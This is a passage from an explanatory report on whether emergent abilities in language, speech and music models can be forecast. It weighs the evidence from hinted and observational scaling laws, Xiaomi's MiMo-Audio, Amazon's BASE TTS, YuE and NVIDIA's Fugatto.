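These are short distances, so the group was generous in counting any forecast within 0.1 nats of the true threshold as a success. They also applied the method to APPS, a hard programming benchmark that Llama 2 almost completely failed at 70 billion parameters. They put the threshold 0.15 nats further on, which they estimated would take a model of about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. No larger Llama 2 exists to test this forecast. Most of the errors on the four benchmarks were well below 0.1 nats, though, and the group also correctly predicted that a second version of OpenLLaMA, trained on different text, would start to succeed on MMLU at a higher loss than the first.

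Snell and colleagues point out that OpenAI had forecast some of GPT-4's abilities from models with a thousandth of its computation, but only for tasks on which the small models were already improving. In November 2026 van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, reached about the same distance from models that scored near zero. They left the models alone and made the test easier, with three kinds of hint:

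- The prompt includes the first part of a worked solution.
- The prompt includes the whole solution with some of the words hidden.
- A stronger "teacher" model, which has seen the solution, influences each token that the small model writes.

More help raised the scores smoothly, much as more scale did, so the group could fit one S-curve to both and use it to predict the score of a large model given no help. In the Delphi family, they used the teacher method on models trained with up to $10^{20}$ FLOPs and predicted the GSM8K score of the $10^{23}$-FLOP model to within 3 points of its true value, 25.9%. An ordinary S-curve fitted to the same small models gave a prediction 13 points too low, and adding models up to $10^{22}$ FLOPs reduced the error by only one point.

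The hints taken from written solutions also improved forecasts on harder tests. For questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition, a standard curve fitted to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models predicted that the 32-billion-parameter version would score almost 100%. It scored 12%, within 3 percentage points of the hinted forecast. Across 19 such comparisons, the hinted forecast was closer than the standard one in 17. The harder tests matter because researchers had not tested the older methods on graduate-level science or olympiad programming, as *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* noted earlier in 2026.

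Small models can therefore hold information about larger ones even when their scores are flat. But the large models already existed when van Adrichem's group made these forecasts, and the group could see which choices worked. On Delphi, one of the two simpler hints gave forecasts that were too low and the other too high, so part of their combined accuracy came from errors cancelling out. The main results also leave out families in which every model scored zero, which the group considered trivial to predict. Someone who didn't know the outcome could still get these families wrong, and including them would show how often the method gives a false alarm.

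### Forecasting a lucky or unlucky run

Forecasts also depend on the random seeds used in training. When van Adrichem and colleagues used only the original run at each size, their average error on Delphi was 10.2 points. Training extra models with different seeds and averaging the results cut the error to 3.3 points. Averaging improves the forecast for a typical model, but a developer who trains one large model uses only one seed, so that model's score may still differ from the forecast.

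Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tried to predict individual runs. He trained 30 small transformers that differed only in their seed and recorded when each formed a previous-token head, the first part of an induction head. The order in which the models formed this head almost perfectly matched the order in which they learnt to copy (rank correlation 0.977). The head typically formed 975 steps before the model learnt to copy, or about 15% of the training run. Howe logged each prediction before the data existed.

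The timing that Baherwani and colleagues found to be random may therefore look random only to someone who watches the scores. However, previous-token heads can be a misleading warning sign. In an artificial language where they were useful for another reason, they appeared in all ten runs in which the model could not learn to copy. Howe removed these false alarms by requiring other parts of the mechanism to be present too. The method works for small models and for abilities whose mechanism researchers already understand, and it gives a forecast during training, after the developer has chosen the model and its data.

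### Learning from everybody's models

Most researchers can't train a series of models, but they can download existing ones. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected benchmark scores for 77 public models from 21 families. Three measures, each a combination of the benchmark scores, accounted for about 97% of the variation between models. The first, a sort of general ability, accounted for nearly 80%. Within a family, this first measure rose linearly with the logarithm of training computation. The same amount of computation produced more ability in some families than in others.

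The group then used these measures to fit S-curves to performance on four tasks from Wei's list of emergent abilities: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, word unscrambling and Persian question answering. With so many models, the apparent jumps became steep but smooth curves. Curves fitted to the weaker models predicted where the stronger ones would start to do well, even when most of the weaker ones were only slightly above chance. The method also predicted how GPT-4 would do on tests of AI agents from the results of less capable models alone.

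Ruan and colleagues published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. The forecasts held up well. Testing on newer models is fairer than hiding the scores of old ones, but the formulas need the new model's results on other benchmarks, so they work only after the model has been trained. To forecast from a training plan, a developer would first have to predict the general measures of ability from computation, and later training makes that harder. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites work showing that models with similar training computation can differ widely because of what developers do afterwards, so it estimates the best attainable score rather than the average.

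Truong's group used a related idea from school testing called item response theory. Each test taker has an ability $\theta$ and each question a difficulty $z$, and the chance of a right answer is $\sigma(\theta - z)$. A model with an ability of 0 gets a question of difficulty 3 right about 5% of the time. If ability rises by 1 with every tenfold increase in computation, a model with a thousand times the computation will get it right half the time. The forecaster can measure ability on easy questions and predict the score on hard ones. A program picks the most informative question for each model, as in some computerised exams, and needs only 50 questions per benchmark.

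Stanford HAI's *New Approach to Scaling Laws Could Change How AI Models Are Trained* (2026) presents this as a less resource-intensive way to predict how the largest language models will scale. Truong and colleagues used only models with 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and tried to predict which of several mixtures of training data would give the best 1-billion-parameter model. Their method matched or beat the usual ones on seven of ten benchmarks and failed on the other three, where the questions were too similar in difficulty. The method reduces the number of test questions needed, but researchers must still train the small models, which Stanford HAI's account of reduced "training demands" obscures.

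### Abilities nobody has thought to test

All these methods start from an ability that someone has already named. Snell's method requires training examples of the task, van Adrichem's requires correct solutions, and Howe's requires knowing which mechanism to look for. Truong's requires questions whose difficulty is already known from other models' results, which the group says limits the method to established benchmarks. Developers could use some of these methods on a dangerous skill they have named, at least if small models respond somewhat to hints or training. Van Adrichem and colleagues hope to extend hints to safety tests but have not tried it. They also expect it to become harder to find problems that models can't already solve but that have verified solutions.

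Researchers can't forecast an ability that nobody has imagined by extrapolating scores, because there are no scores for it. In the reoffending experiment by Ganguli's group, accuracy rose gradually, so a forecast might well have worked, but nobody had thought of the task.

General measures of ability offer some help. Ruan's group used three such measures to predict performance on tasks that had played no part in building them. A new model's position on these measures therefore suggests that it will do better on many tests that nobody has written yet, but not what those tests will be. Once someone thinks of a task, they can try it on dozens of public models and fit a curve within days, provided that some of those models can already do it a little.

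## The case that speech models gain new abilities suddenly

Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company, has reported a jump in a speech model that closely resembles the ones in language models. Its model, MiMo-Audio, has 7 billion parameters and predicts both text and sound. In *MiMo-Audio* (2025), the company's LLM-Core team describes training it on more than 100 million hours of speech, about ten times as much as any earlier open model had used. For roughly the first 0.7 trillion training tokens, the model could hardly do several speech tasks at all. Its scores then rose sharply, went on improving more slowly, and levelled off. (*MiMo-Audio* first appeared in September 2025, and a slightly revised version followed in December.)

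### Setting a task with recordings

Xiaomi's team tested few-shot learning with recordings in place of written examples. One of its tasks is voice conversion, which means repeating what one person said in another person's voice:

1. The prompt starts with 16 pairs of recordings. In each pair, speaker A says a sentence and then speaker B says the same sentence.
2. A new recording of speaker A follows, with a sentence that does not occur in the examples.
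3. The model predicts the sound that comes next. If it has picked up the pattern, the result is the new sentence in speaker B's voice.

The prompt contains no instruction. Translation works the same way, with each English sentence followed by its Chinese translation. The speakers vary from pair to pair, so the meaning is the only consistent link between the two recordings. Other tasks are changing a speaker's emotion or speed and removing noise. Xiaomi's demonstration page also includes examples of turning ordinary speech into a whisper and adding barking or thunder to a recording.

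The team also made a spoken version of MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, called SpeechMMLU. A commercial text-to-speech program converted 8,549 questions from 34 subjects to speech, and each prompt included five solved examples. The question and answer could each be text or speech, giving four versions of the test.

Xiaomi tracked scores during training for voice conversion, translation, and the two versions of SpeechMMLU that require a spoken answer. All four scores rose at about the same point. The team calls this a phase transition and suggests that a single underlying speech skill was developing.

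Xiaomi's team also calls the result a "GPT-3 moment" for speech. They say earlier speech models needed separate fine-tuning for dialogue, translation or voice conversion, much as language models did before GPT-3. They attribute the change to sound tokens that keep nearly all the information in a recording and to much more speech data.

The claim is mainly that these skills appeared suddenly and without direct training, rather than that they were unpredictable. The team wrote that it expected GPT-3-like learning from examples, although there is no sign that anyone said in advance where the threshold would be. Voice conversion is the best example of an untrained skill, since none of the model's training tasks was aimed at it. SpeechMMLU is a weaker example, because the model was trained both to transcribe speech and to read text aloud, and it started from a text model that could already answer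 the questions in writing.

### Where the 0.7 trillion tokens begin

In MiMo-Audio, one network encodes sound, a language model processes it together with text, and another network predicts the sound tokens of the reply. Xiaomi trained the model in two stages. In the first, it trained only the encoding network and the language model.

| | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Text tokens | 1.2 trillion | 2.6 trillion |
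| Sound tokens | 1.4 trillion | 2.4 trillion |
| Equivalent hours of sound | 62 million | 107 million |
| Loss measured on | Text only | Text and sound |
| Network that predicts sound | Not trained | Trained |

The hours are based on the team's way of counting, which treats each group of sound covering 0.16 seconds as one token. In the first stage, the model learnt from ordinary text, transcripts, descriptions of recordings, and passages that switch between speech and text. In the second stage, it also learnt to continue a recording and to read text aloud, with or without a requested style.

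The horizontal axis of Xiaomi's charts runs from 0 to 2 trillion training tokens. The paper does not state which stage this covers, but the count must begin with the second stage, unless the charts come from a separate run that the paper does not describe. The first stage used 2.6 trillion tokens, so a count that began there would end before the stage did. The model learnt to answer aloud after 0.7 trillion tokens, which it could not have done in the first stage because the network that predicts sound was not trained then.

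This makes the flat part of the curves much less surprising. All four tasks need a reply in sound, and at the left edge of the charts the network that predicts sound had learnt nothing. The scores therefore had to start at the bottom, even if the language model could already produce the right words.

The threshold is also lower than the headline figure of 100 million hours suggests. If the 0.7 trillion tokens had the same mix as the whole second stage, about 340 billion of them, or 15 million hours, were sound. The model had therefore been trained to produce speech on roughly that amount of sound when its scores rose, after being trained to understand speech on 62 million hours in the first stage.

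However, MiMo-Audio could probably speak intelligibly well before it had been trained on 0.7 trillion tokens. *BASE TTS* (Łajszczak, Cámbara and colleagues, 2024) describes an Amazon model that learnt to read text aloud from 100,000 hours of speech. When a speech recogniser transcribed its output, 6.5% of the words were wrong. Xiaomi's sound tokens hold nearly four times as many bits per second as Amazon's, so MiMo-Audio had more to learn, but it was also trained on 150 times as much speech, or 15 million hours, in the second stage alone. If it could already speak intelligibly, it still lacked something else, perhaps the ability to continue a pattern of recordings, which is the ability that Xiaomi says emerged.

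Xiaomi could test this by measuring how well each checkpoint reads ordinary text aloud. If reading aloud improved at the same point as the other scores, the jump would mostly reflect the model learning to speak. If it improved much earlier, Xiaomi's interpretation would be more convincing. Scores for text answers to spoken questions would also help, because text answers don't depend on the untrained network. However, the charts of the jump include only tasks with spoken output.

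### Marking a spoken answer

Pass/fail scoring can create a jump in speech as it does in text. If a program transcribes an answer and accepts it only when every word is intelligible, the formula $p^L$ gives these results:

| Chance that a word is intelligible | One-word answers accepted | Three-word answers accepted | 20-word answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 13% | 0.0001% |
| 80% | 80% | 51% | 1% |
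| 90% | 90% | 73% | 12% |
| 95% | 95% | 86% | 36% |
| 99% | 99% | 97% | 82% |

At 90% accuracy per word, most listeners would follow a 20-word answer easily, but the program would reject seven out of eight such answers. Improving per-word accuracy from 90% to 99% would raise the score on one-word answers only from 90% to 99%. SpeechMMLU is a multiple-choice test, so its answers may be as short as a letter or a phrase. If so, their length would explain little of the jump.

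A more important effect is that a spoken exam combines several skills in one score. The model has to understand the question, know the answer and say it clearly. Suppose it understands 95% of the questions, knows the answers to 72% of those, and says a fraction $s$ of its answers clearly enough to mark. Ignoring lucky guesses, its score is

$$0.95 \times 0.72 \times s = 0.68\,s$$

As $s$ goes from 0 to 1, the score rises from 0 to 68%, even though the model learns no new facts and gets no better at understanding questions. The finished MiMo-Audio scored 69.1% with spoken questions and answers.

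The low starting point supports this explanation. A score near zero, far below the 25% that guessing would give, means the model is failing to give valid answers, as in Zhao and colleagues' MMLU experiment.

Scoring can't explain everything, though, because two of the four charts use continuous metrics. For translation, Xiaomi used COMET, which uses a trained model to rate translations. That chart's scale runs from 45 to 75, so the paper's description of abilities emerging from "a near-zero baseline" doesn't literally fit it. COMET rates text, so someone presumably had to transcribe the speech first, and an unclear recording would have lowered the score of even a perfect translation.

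Voice conversion is better evidence. Its score has no pass mark and measures how closely the output resembles the target speaker's voice, which can be recognisable even when some of the words are unclear. But this score also depends on the network that predicts sound, and the model's imitation was still far from perfect. The chart's scale stops at 40%, while the similarity is 85 to 89% when Xiaomi's tokenizer encodes a recording and rebuilds it. These figures are comparable only if the team measured both in the same way.

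For emotion, speed and noise removal, the team published sample recordings instead of scores, because programs can't easily judge the results. So the evidence for a jump covers only two of the speech-to-speech tasks. The team also admits that the model learns less well from examples when speech has background music or the sounds are complex.

### Three other models with 7 billion parameters

Xiaomi compared the finished MiMo-Audio with three open models of the same size, before any of them had been trained to follow instructions. The first four columns of scores are for the versions of SpeechMMLU, and the last is for MMAU, a set of questions about recordings of speech, music and other sounds.

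| Model | Text to text | Speech to text | Text to speech | Speech to speech | MMAU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-Audio | 72.5 | 69.5 | 71.5 | 69.1 | 66.0 |
| Step-Audio2-mini | 74.1 | 67.8 | 63.4 | 51.8 | 60.3 |
| Kimi-Audio | 70.7 | 67.9 | 0.0 | 11.8 | 28.6 |
| Baichuan-Audio | 71.1 | 29.9 | 16.7 | 31.9 | 25.9 |

All four models score about the same on knowledge questions in text. When both question and answer are spoken, the score of Xiaomi's MiMo-Audio drops by only 3.4 points, compared with 22.3 for Step-Audio2-mini, 39.2 for Baichuan-Audio and 58.9 for Kimi-Audio. This is the best evidence that MiMo-Audio can do something its rivals couldn't.

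Kimi-Audio's results show that a score of zero on one task can wrongly suggest that a model lacks the knowledge being tested. Kimi-Audio scored zero on the text-to-speech task, which has text questions and spoken answers, but it got some answers right when the questions were spoken too. When it could answer in text, it handled spoken questions almost as well as MiMo-Audio did. It could evidently produce speech and answer many of the questions, so it probably scored zero because it failed to follow the format of the examples.

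Step-Audio2-mini is evidence against the idea that a model needs to train on an enormous amount of speech to give spoken answers. According to Xiaomi, no earlier open model had used more than about a tenth as much speech as MiMo-Audio. But Step-Audio2-mini scored 63.4 and 51.8 on the two versions with spoken answers, far above guessing, and it beat MiMo-Audio on the environmental sounds in MMAU by 67.9 to 65.2.

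The comparison can't isolate the effect of scale, because the models also differ in their tokenizers, design and training tasks. Xiaomi built SpeechMMLU itself. It also tested every model with the same kind of few-shot prompt, which may suit models trained on long, varied recordings better than models meant to be fine-tuned.

### One run of one model

Xiaomi compared one model with earlier versions of itself. The loss-based definition by Du and colleagues allows this, but Xiaomi's charts don't show whether a smaller model would have lacked the ability altogether, which is what most people ask about emergence. A model with 1 billion parameters might have made the same jump a little later or not at all.

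A half-trained model also differs from one whose developers planned to stop there. In the second stage, Xiaomi gradually shrank the adjustments to the model's parameters on a schedule for 5 trillion tokens. A run planned for 1 trillion tokens would have shrunk them sooner and might have reached the same scores at a different point.

MiMo-Audio was trained only once, so nobody knows how much the threshold depends on luck. In a second run, the jump might come at 0.4 or 1.2 trillion tokens. Luck strongly affected the timing in Baherwani and colleagues' small language models. It seems to matter less in larger models, but no one has checked this for speech.

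The four scores rose at the same time, which suggests a common cause, since independent skills would probably appear at different times. The cause may be the general skill with speech that Xiaomi proposes, the sound-predicting network becoming good enough to use, or the ability to learn from examples extending to sound. The last possibility fits the argument by Lu and others that many supposedly separate emergent abilities are in-context learning, since all four tests put solved examples in the prompt. Xiaomi could investigate by testing each checkpoint on the tasks with zero, one, four and 16 examples.

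No other group appears to have repeated the experiment, and doing so from the beginning would be very expensive. Xiaomi released the tokenizer, the finished model and the tests. If it also released the checkpoints from around 0.7 trillion tokens, other researchers could look for the cause of the jump without training anything.

*MOSS-Audio-Tokenizer* (2026) reports a related experiment in which a tokenizer's accuracy at rebuilding recordings improved smoothly and predictably as its size and training computation increased. This doesn't contradict Xiaomi's result, because rebuilding a recording is a much narrower task than learning from examples. But it shows that a component of a speech model can improve steadily even if the abilities built on it appear suddenly.

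### Amazon's three sizes

Amazon had claimed emergence in speech more than a year before Xiaomi, with a text-to-speech (TTS) model called BASE TTS, short for Big Adaptive Streamable TTS with Emergent abilities. The model turns text into sound tokens and then into a recording. Unlike Xiaomi's team, Łajszczak and colleagues trained their model from scratch, and they trained three sizes.

They wanted to know whether a larger model would read difficult sentences as a person would. For this they wrote 140 English sentences, 20 in each of seven categories:

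- compound nouns, such as a long description of a holiday cottage, where the stress has to fall in the right place
- emotions, such as a character squealing with delight
- foreign words, such as "mise en place"
- paralinguistics, meaning sounds like "shhh" and ways of speaking like whispering
- punctuation, including symbols such as @ and #
- questions
- complicated syntax, such as a sentence with one clause nested inside another

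A linguist rated each recording from 1 to 3. For emotions, 1 meant no audible emotion, 2 meant some but not enough, and 3 meant the right emotion. In a separate test, ordinary listeners rated how natural the recordings sounded from 0 to 100.

| Version | Parameters | Hours of speech | Linguist's average ratings | Naturalness, male voice | Naturalness, female voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 150 million | 1,000 | Below 1.75 in every category, and below 1.25 for emotions, foreign words and paralinguistics | 61.5 | 68.1 |
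| Medium | 400 million | 10,000 | At least 1.75 in every category | 70.5 | 72.0 |
| Large | 980 million | 100,000 | Slightly better in most categories, but only about 2.0 for emotions and paralinguistics | 72.2 | 72.3 |

Amazon's team describes a "universal jump" from the small to the medium version and concludes that emergent abilities start to appear there. In its list of contributions, the team also describes the same results as "monotonic improvement in quality". The two descriptions are compatible, because monotonic only means that quality never falls as the model grows, which is true of both a sudden jump and a smooth curve that rises quickly and then flattens.

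Three model sizes are too few to distinguish a sudden jump from gradual improvement. Each step up used ten times as much training speech and about two and a half times as many parameters, which is roughly a 25-fold increase in computation. Quality could have climbed gradually between the small and medium models. To show that an ability stays absent and then appears, Amazon would also have needed flat results across several models below the threshold, and it had only one model there.

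The rating scale makes the jump look sharper. A voice that becomes slightly warmer with each increase in model size gets a 1 until the linguist notices some emotion, then a 2. Averaging over 20 sentences smooths this out only if different sentences go from 1 to 2 at different sizes. The listeners' scale is much finer, and their scores rose by 9.0 and 3.9 points at the first increase in size and by 1.7 and 0.3 at the second, though the 0.3-point rise was not statistically significant. This looks like rapid improvement followed by diminishing returns, although the listeners, like the linguist, would have missed a sudden change between the two smallest sizes.

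The claim that these skills were untrained is stronger. Nobody labelled the recordings as whispered or excited, so the model had to infer the delivery from the text alone. But the speakers presumably whispered when a story called for it, and 1,000 hours may contain too few examples to learn from. Since data and parameters grew together, the experiment can't show whether the small version needed more parameters or just more speech.

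It is easy to mistake the effect of better data for an effect of scale. For example, the first transcripts came from a speech recogniser that rarely wrote parentheses. The team then found the original texts for about half the material and restored the punctuation, which increased the number of parentheses about 200-fold. After that, the models no longer made frequent glitches on parentheses. Someone who compared an old model with a new, larger one would have seen a new ability and might have attributed it to the larger size.

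### Testing today's voices on difficult sentences

In *EmergentTTS-Eval*, Manku, Tang and colleagues (2025) extended Amazon's sentences into a much larger test. They dropped compound nouns, which current systems handle well, and merged punctuation into other categories. They added a category for complex pronunciation, with web addresses, equations, phone numbers and tongue-twisters. A language model wrote more sentences and then made each one harder in three rounds, for a total of 1,645.

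Human experts would need too long to rate seven hours of audio from every system, so an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, does it. It hears the same sentence from the system under test and from a fixed rival, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini-tts, in random order, and picks the better one. The win rate is

$$\frac{\text{wins} + 0.5 \times \text{ties}}{\text{comparisons}}$$

so a system that is exactly as good as the rival scores 50%. Manku and colleagues had eight people judge 512 pairs of recordings, and the AI judge ranked eight systems in nearly the same order as they did (rank correlation 0.905). It was too generous to a few systems, however, and it sometimes heard pronunciation errors that weren't there.

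In 2025 the scores ranged from 8.9% for Bark, an open model, to 65.2% for a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with a voice called Ballad. The best open model, Orpheus, scored 30.1%. Open models have since improved. *dots.tts Technical Report* (2026) reports 49.2% for its system, the highest of the open models it compares, and *Fish Audio S2 Technical Report* (2026) reports 81.9% for its own. The Fish Audio score isn't comparable with the others, because the developers first had another AI model, Gemini 3 Pro, rewrite all the sentences to show how well their system follows detailed instructions.

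The test compares finished products from different companies, which differ in size, data, voice and much else, so it doesn't measure emergence, despite its name. A score of 80% on whispering and sighing means that a system usually beats its rival at them, but not that it gained the skill suddenly or without being trained for it. To look for emergence, researchers would have to run the test on many sizes of one model.

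The results also show that a voice system's abilities depend on more than scale. The same OpenAI model scored 58.0% with one voice and 65.2% with another. An extra stage of training raised the win rate of dots.tts on complicated syntax from 58% to 66% but lowered it on emotions from 73% to 64%. Manku and colleagues got the largest change without altering the speech model, by having a language model first spell out the symbols and abbreviations in each sentence. This raised the win rate of gpt-4o-mini-tts on complex pronunciation from 52% to 77%.

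## Untrained skills and unintended behaviour in music and voice models

Developers of music models also report emergent abilities, but they mostly mean skills they did not explicitly train for, whether or not those skills appeared suddenly. An early case is AudioLM, which Google researchers presented in 2022. They trained it on piano recordings without sheet music, and it could continue a piece coherently from a short opening. It was not explicitly taught harmony, but it was trained to predict how recordings continue, and piano recordings are full of harmony, so its training in effect covered the skill.

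The same doubt applies to the later claims. The model is imitating its training recordings if they already contained the skill, and recombining them if they contained only its parts. A skill is new in a stronger sense only if neither imitation nor recombination explains it.

### Growling, scat singing and Beijing Opera

The longest list of such skills comes from YuE, an open model that turns lyrics into songs of up to five minutes. It works like a language model, predicting one token for the voice and one for the accompaniment at each moment, and a smaller network then adds the acoustic detail. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *YuE*, describe training it on 650,000 hours of music from the internet and 70,000 hours of speech. They write that scaling up the model unlocked new abilities, including these:

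| Skill listed as emergent | What the training contained | Most likely description |
|---|---|---|
| Death growl, bel canto and Beijing Opera singing | A very varied music collection, which the developers had deliberately enriched with styles from different cultures | Imitation |
| Scat singing when the lyrics of a jazz song run out | Presumably jazz songs with scat passages | Imitation |
| Multi-part harmony in unaccompanied singing | Presumably choirs and vocal groups | Imitation |
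| Chinese gangsta rap with a shamisen, a Japanese lute | Presumably each style separately | Recombination |
| Switching language within a song | Songs in several languages, perhaps some mixed ones | Imitation or recombination |
| Copying a singer's voice from a short recording | A training task designed for it | Trained skill |
| Turning a Japanese woman's pop song into English rap by a man | The same task, but without such changes | Recombination |

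The way YuE generates songs largely explains the scat singing, even though it sounds the most like a spontaneous decision. The program gives the model the lyrics for one section of a song, such as a verse, and the model produces sound until it predicts that the section is over. If the words run out early, the model has to fill the remaining time with other sounds. Lyric sheets rarely include scat syllables, so the model would have learned from jazz recordings that singers often continue with nonsense syllables after the written words end. The harmonica solos that YuE inserts into pauses in folk songs probably have the same origin.

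YuE's voice cloning is a trained skill. In the last phase of training, the researchers placed a 20 to 40 second excerpt from a song before the song itself so that the model would learn to match it, and the paper lists voice cloning among the abilities this method was designed to produce. When the researchers introduced the excerpts earlier, the model learnt to copy them instead of composing, and removing them later did not fix this. YuE's transformation of Japanese pop into English rap does go beyond its training, because the excerpt and the song had always come from the same recording and so usually shared a singer, a language and a style. Xiaomi's voice conversion is more plausibly an untrained skill than YuE's voice cloning.

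Yuan and colleagues also checked whether YuE copies whole songs. They gave it 30 seconds of each of 1,200 training songs and the original lyrics, then used a program that recognises cover versions to compare the results with the training songs. The generated songs resembled the training songs much less than cover versions resemble each other, although short percussion loops sometimes recurred. This makes wholesale copying unlikely, but the program compares melodies across entire songs, so it would not detect a copied growling style. Testing whether YuE could produce a death growl without training examples would require removing every recording that contains one, retraining the model and prompting it for a growl.

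### Three sizes of YuE

The researchers compared versions with 0.5, 2 and 7 billion parameters. They trained the two smaller versions on 500 billion tokens and the largest on 1.75 trillion. Between the 2- and 7-billion-parameter versions, size and training data both grew 3.5-fold, and computation about twelvefold. Listeners preferred the larger versions, both for their musicality and for how closely they followed the lyrics, but only the comparison between the two smaller versions isolates the effect of size.

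These preferences also can't show whether quality jumped as the models grew. Listeners heard songs in pairs and chose the better one. If they always chose the larger model's song, the three versions would win 0%, 50% and 100% of their comparisons, whether each increase in size brought a huge improvement or a barely audible one.

A finer measure is the share of sung words that a speech recogniser got wrong, which was about 70% for the 0.5-billion-parameter version and about 20% for the 7-billion-parameter one. That is a large improvement, but two model sizes can't show whether it was gradual or sudden, and the two versions again had different amounts of training. None of these comparisons covers the skills on the emergent list, so the smallest YuE may also have been able to growl.

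Larger models sometimes performed worse. In an early attempt, Yuan and colleagues first trained models on music without lyrics or descriptions, then fine-tuned them to sing a given text. Models with less than a billion parameters had moderate success, but the 7-billion-parameter model failed. The researchers suspect that it had become too fixed in general patterns to learn the link between text and voice. They solved the problem by training on a mix of tasks from the start, including reading text aloud. Tests of the first method alone would have suggested that models lose the ability to follow lyrics as they get larger.

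In the essay *Why I Want to Teach AGI Music*, Yuan, who led the project, writes that if a small model shows no sign of working, a bigger one usually won't work either. He gives the example of a 0.5-billion-parameter model that can't produce valid sound after tens of billions of tokens. The team had also found that some types of sound token still gave mostly noise at 7 billion parameters. Yuan's rule fits poorly with the usual account of emergence, and Wei drew the opposite lesson from the flat scores of small language models. The rule is sensible when training is expensive, but a team that follows it will abandon the experiments in which an ability could have appeared suddenly at a larger scale.

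### Saxophones that bark

NVIDIA's Fugatto generates and edits speech, music and other sounds according to written instructions. *Fugatto 1* (Valle, Badlani and colleagues, 2025) uses Wei and colleagues' definition of emergence. The developers trained versions with 0.8, 1.4 and 2.5 billion parameters on the same mixture of data, so the comparison is cleaner than YuE's. The larger versions could produce a barking saxophone, a sound the developers say was absent from the training data. The smallest could not produce comparable sounds.

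The barking saxophone is the closest any of these music and sound models comes to satisfying that definition, but the evidence is thin. The developers call the observation informal and support it with sample recordings instead of ratings. It is also hard to be sure that a sound is absent from at least 50,000 hours of audio, especially when other AI models wrote many of the captions. Even if it was absent, the training data presumably included saxophones and dogs, so the model recombined familiar sounds, though its ability to do so may still depend on its size.

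Some of Fugatto's combinations come from a technique called ComposableART, which works while the model is generating. Fugatto is a close relative of a diffusion model, and at each step its network estimates in which direction to change the sound. For two instructions, such as "thunder" and "rain", the program obtains a direction for each and adds them:

$$\tilde v = \sum_k w_k\Big(v(c_k) + \gamma\,\big(v(c_k) - v(\varnothing)\big)\Big)$$

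Here $v(c_k)$ is the direction for instruction $c_k$, $v(\varnothing)$ is the direction with no instruction, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly the instructions affect the result. The user chooses the weights $w_k$, and a negative weight steers the result away from a sound.

Valle and colleagues tested this on pairs of sounds from a list of ten, and compared it with asking in words. When they asked for one sound "and NOT" another, the result had a similarity of 0.17 to the excluded sound and only 0.02 to the requested one, out of a maximum of 1. Subtracting the excluded sound's direction changed these to −0.04 and 0.06. Fugatto therefore failed to follow a simple negation, and the user's arithmetic compensated for it. A combination made this way is little evidence of what the model has learnt to combine by itself.

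The developers also list tasks Fugatto can do without specific training, such as singing in a voice it has heard only speaking. They measured one such skill, playing a simple tune from digital notes. The training pieces had eight instrumental parts on average, while the test used 250 short melodies with one note at a time. With the best setting, the average pitch error was 1.00, compared with 0.21 for the measuring method alone. The model evidently followed the tunes roughly, though playing one part may be easier than playing eight.

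### Whole songs and wordless voices

Stability AI built a diffusion model that generates up to 4 minutes 45 seconds of music at once. In *Long-Form Music Generation with Latent Diffusion*, Evans, Zukowski and colleagues (2024) asked whether the model could learn musical structure, such as an opening theme that returns later, without semantic tokens. AudioLM's developers had thought that semantic tokens held a long piece together.

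The model learned structure without them. Evans and colleagues first trained it on stretches of up to 3 minutes 10 seconds, and report hearing well-structured music only after they extended this limit. The longer window explains this apparent threshold because it holds more than 90% of the recordings in full, so the model could learn how whole pieces are built. With a shorter window, it would have seen many of them only in part.

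The developers' listening test doesn't show how sharp the change was, because the same finished model made all the pieces. On a scale from 1 to 5, 26 music producers and researchers rated the structure of full-length pieces at 4.0 and of two-minute pieces at 3.5. The developers had also chosen especially good samples for the test.

When a user asks the same model for vocals, it produces voice-like melodies with no intelligible words. Its training music included some songs with vocals, but the developers never gave it the lyrics because they were interested in instrumental music. The model could therefore learn what a voice sounds like, but had no text to connect with the syllables. Nobody planned this incomplete imitation as a feature, but the developers think it has artistic value of its own.

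The model can also turn a beatboxer's rhythm into a realistic drum track. A user starts the diffusion process from a recording with noise added, instead of from pure noise, and describes the desired result. The model had no training task for turning voices into drums, but researchers had already used this technique with other diffusion models, so the skill was not unexpected.

### Testing whether a model represents musical keys

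Researchers can use a probe to check whether a model has learnt something general about music, such as what key a piece is in, which listening to samples can't show. A probe is a small classifier that they train to read a property from the model's internal activity while leaving the model unchanged. If the probe succeeds on new recordings, the activity contains information about that property.

Yuan and colleagues probed YuE with an existing set of tests. It scored 67.0% on key recognition, with partial credit for closely related keys, compared with 65.6% for MERT, a model built for analysing music, and 16.0% for CLAP, a model that matches sounds with descriptions. CLAP was nearly as good as YuE at recognising genres, so a model can learn a lot about music without representing keys well. Because YuE's training descriptions covered genre, instruments and mood, it must have learned most of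 what it represents about keys from the music.

This is better evidence of an untrained skill than a striking sample, because nobody chose the best result by ear. But a probe can find information that the model never uses when it composes. To test whether the model uses it, researchers would need to change the relevant activity and check whether the music changes key, much as Baherwani and colleagues transplanted attention patterns in language models. The tests covered only one version of YuE, so they can't show at what model size the information appears, and they didn't cover chords or tempo. The team tried to let users set the tempo, but dropped the feature because tempo was linked to the length of the lyrics and controlling it made the model follow the lyrics less well.

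### No dependable score for music

To detect a sudden gain, researchers need a score to plot against scale, but most available scores for music don't measure what listeners care about. Yuan's team had 40 people compare songs from YuE and four commercial systems, then calculated how well various automatic measures correlated with the listeners' judgements. A correlation of 1 or −1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means none.

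| Automatic measure | Listeners' judgement | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Vocal range | Overall musicality | 0.86 |
| Match between music and description (CLaMP 3) | Overall musicality | 0.33 |
| Match between music and description (CLAP) | How well the song follows the lyrics | −0.25 |
| Estimated production quality | Attractiveness of the melody | −0.03 |
| Statistical distance from real music (FAD) | Sound quality of the voice | −0.11 |

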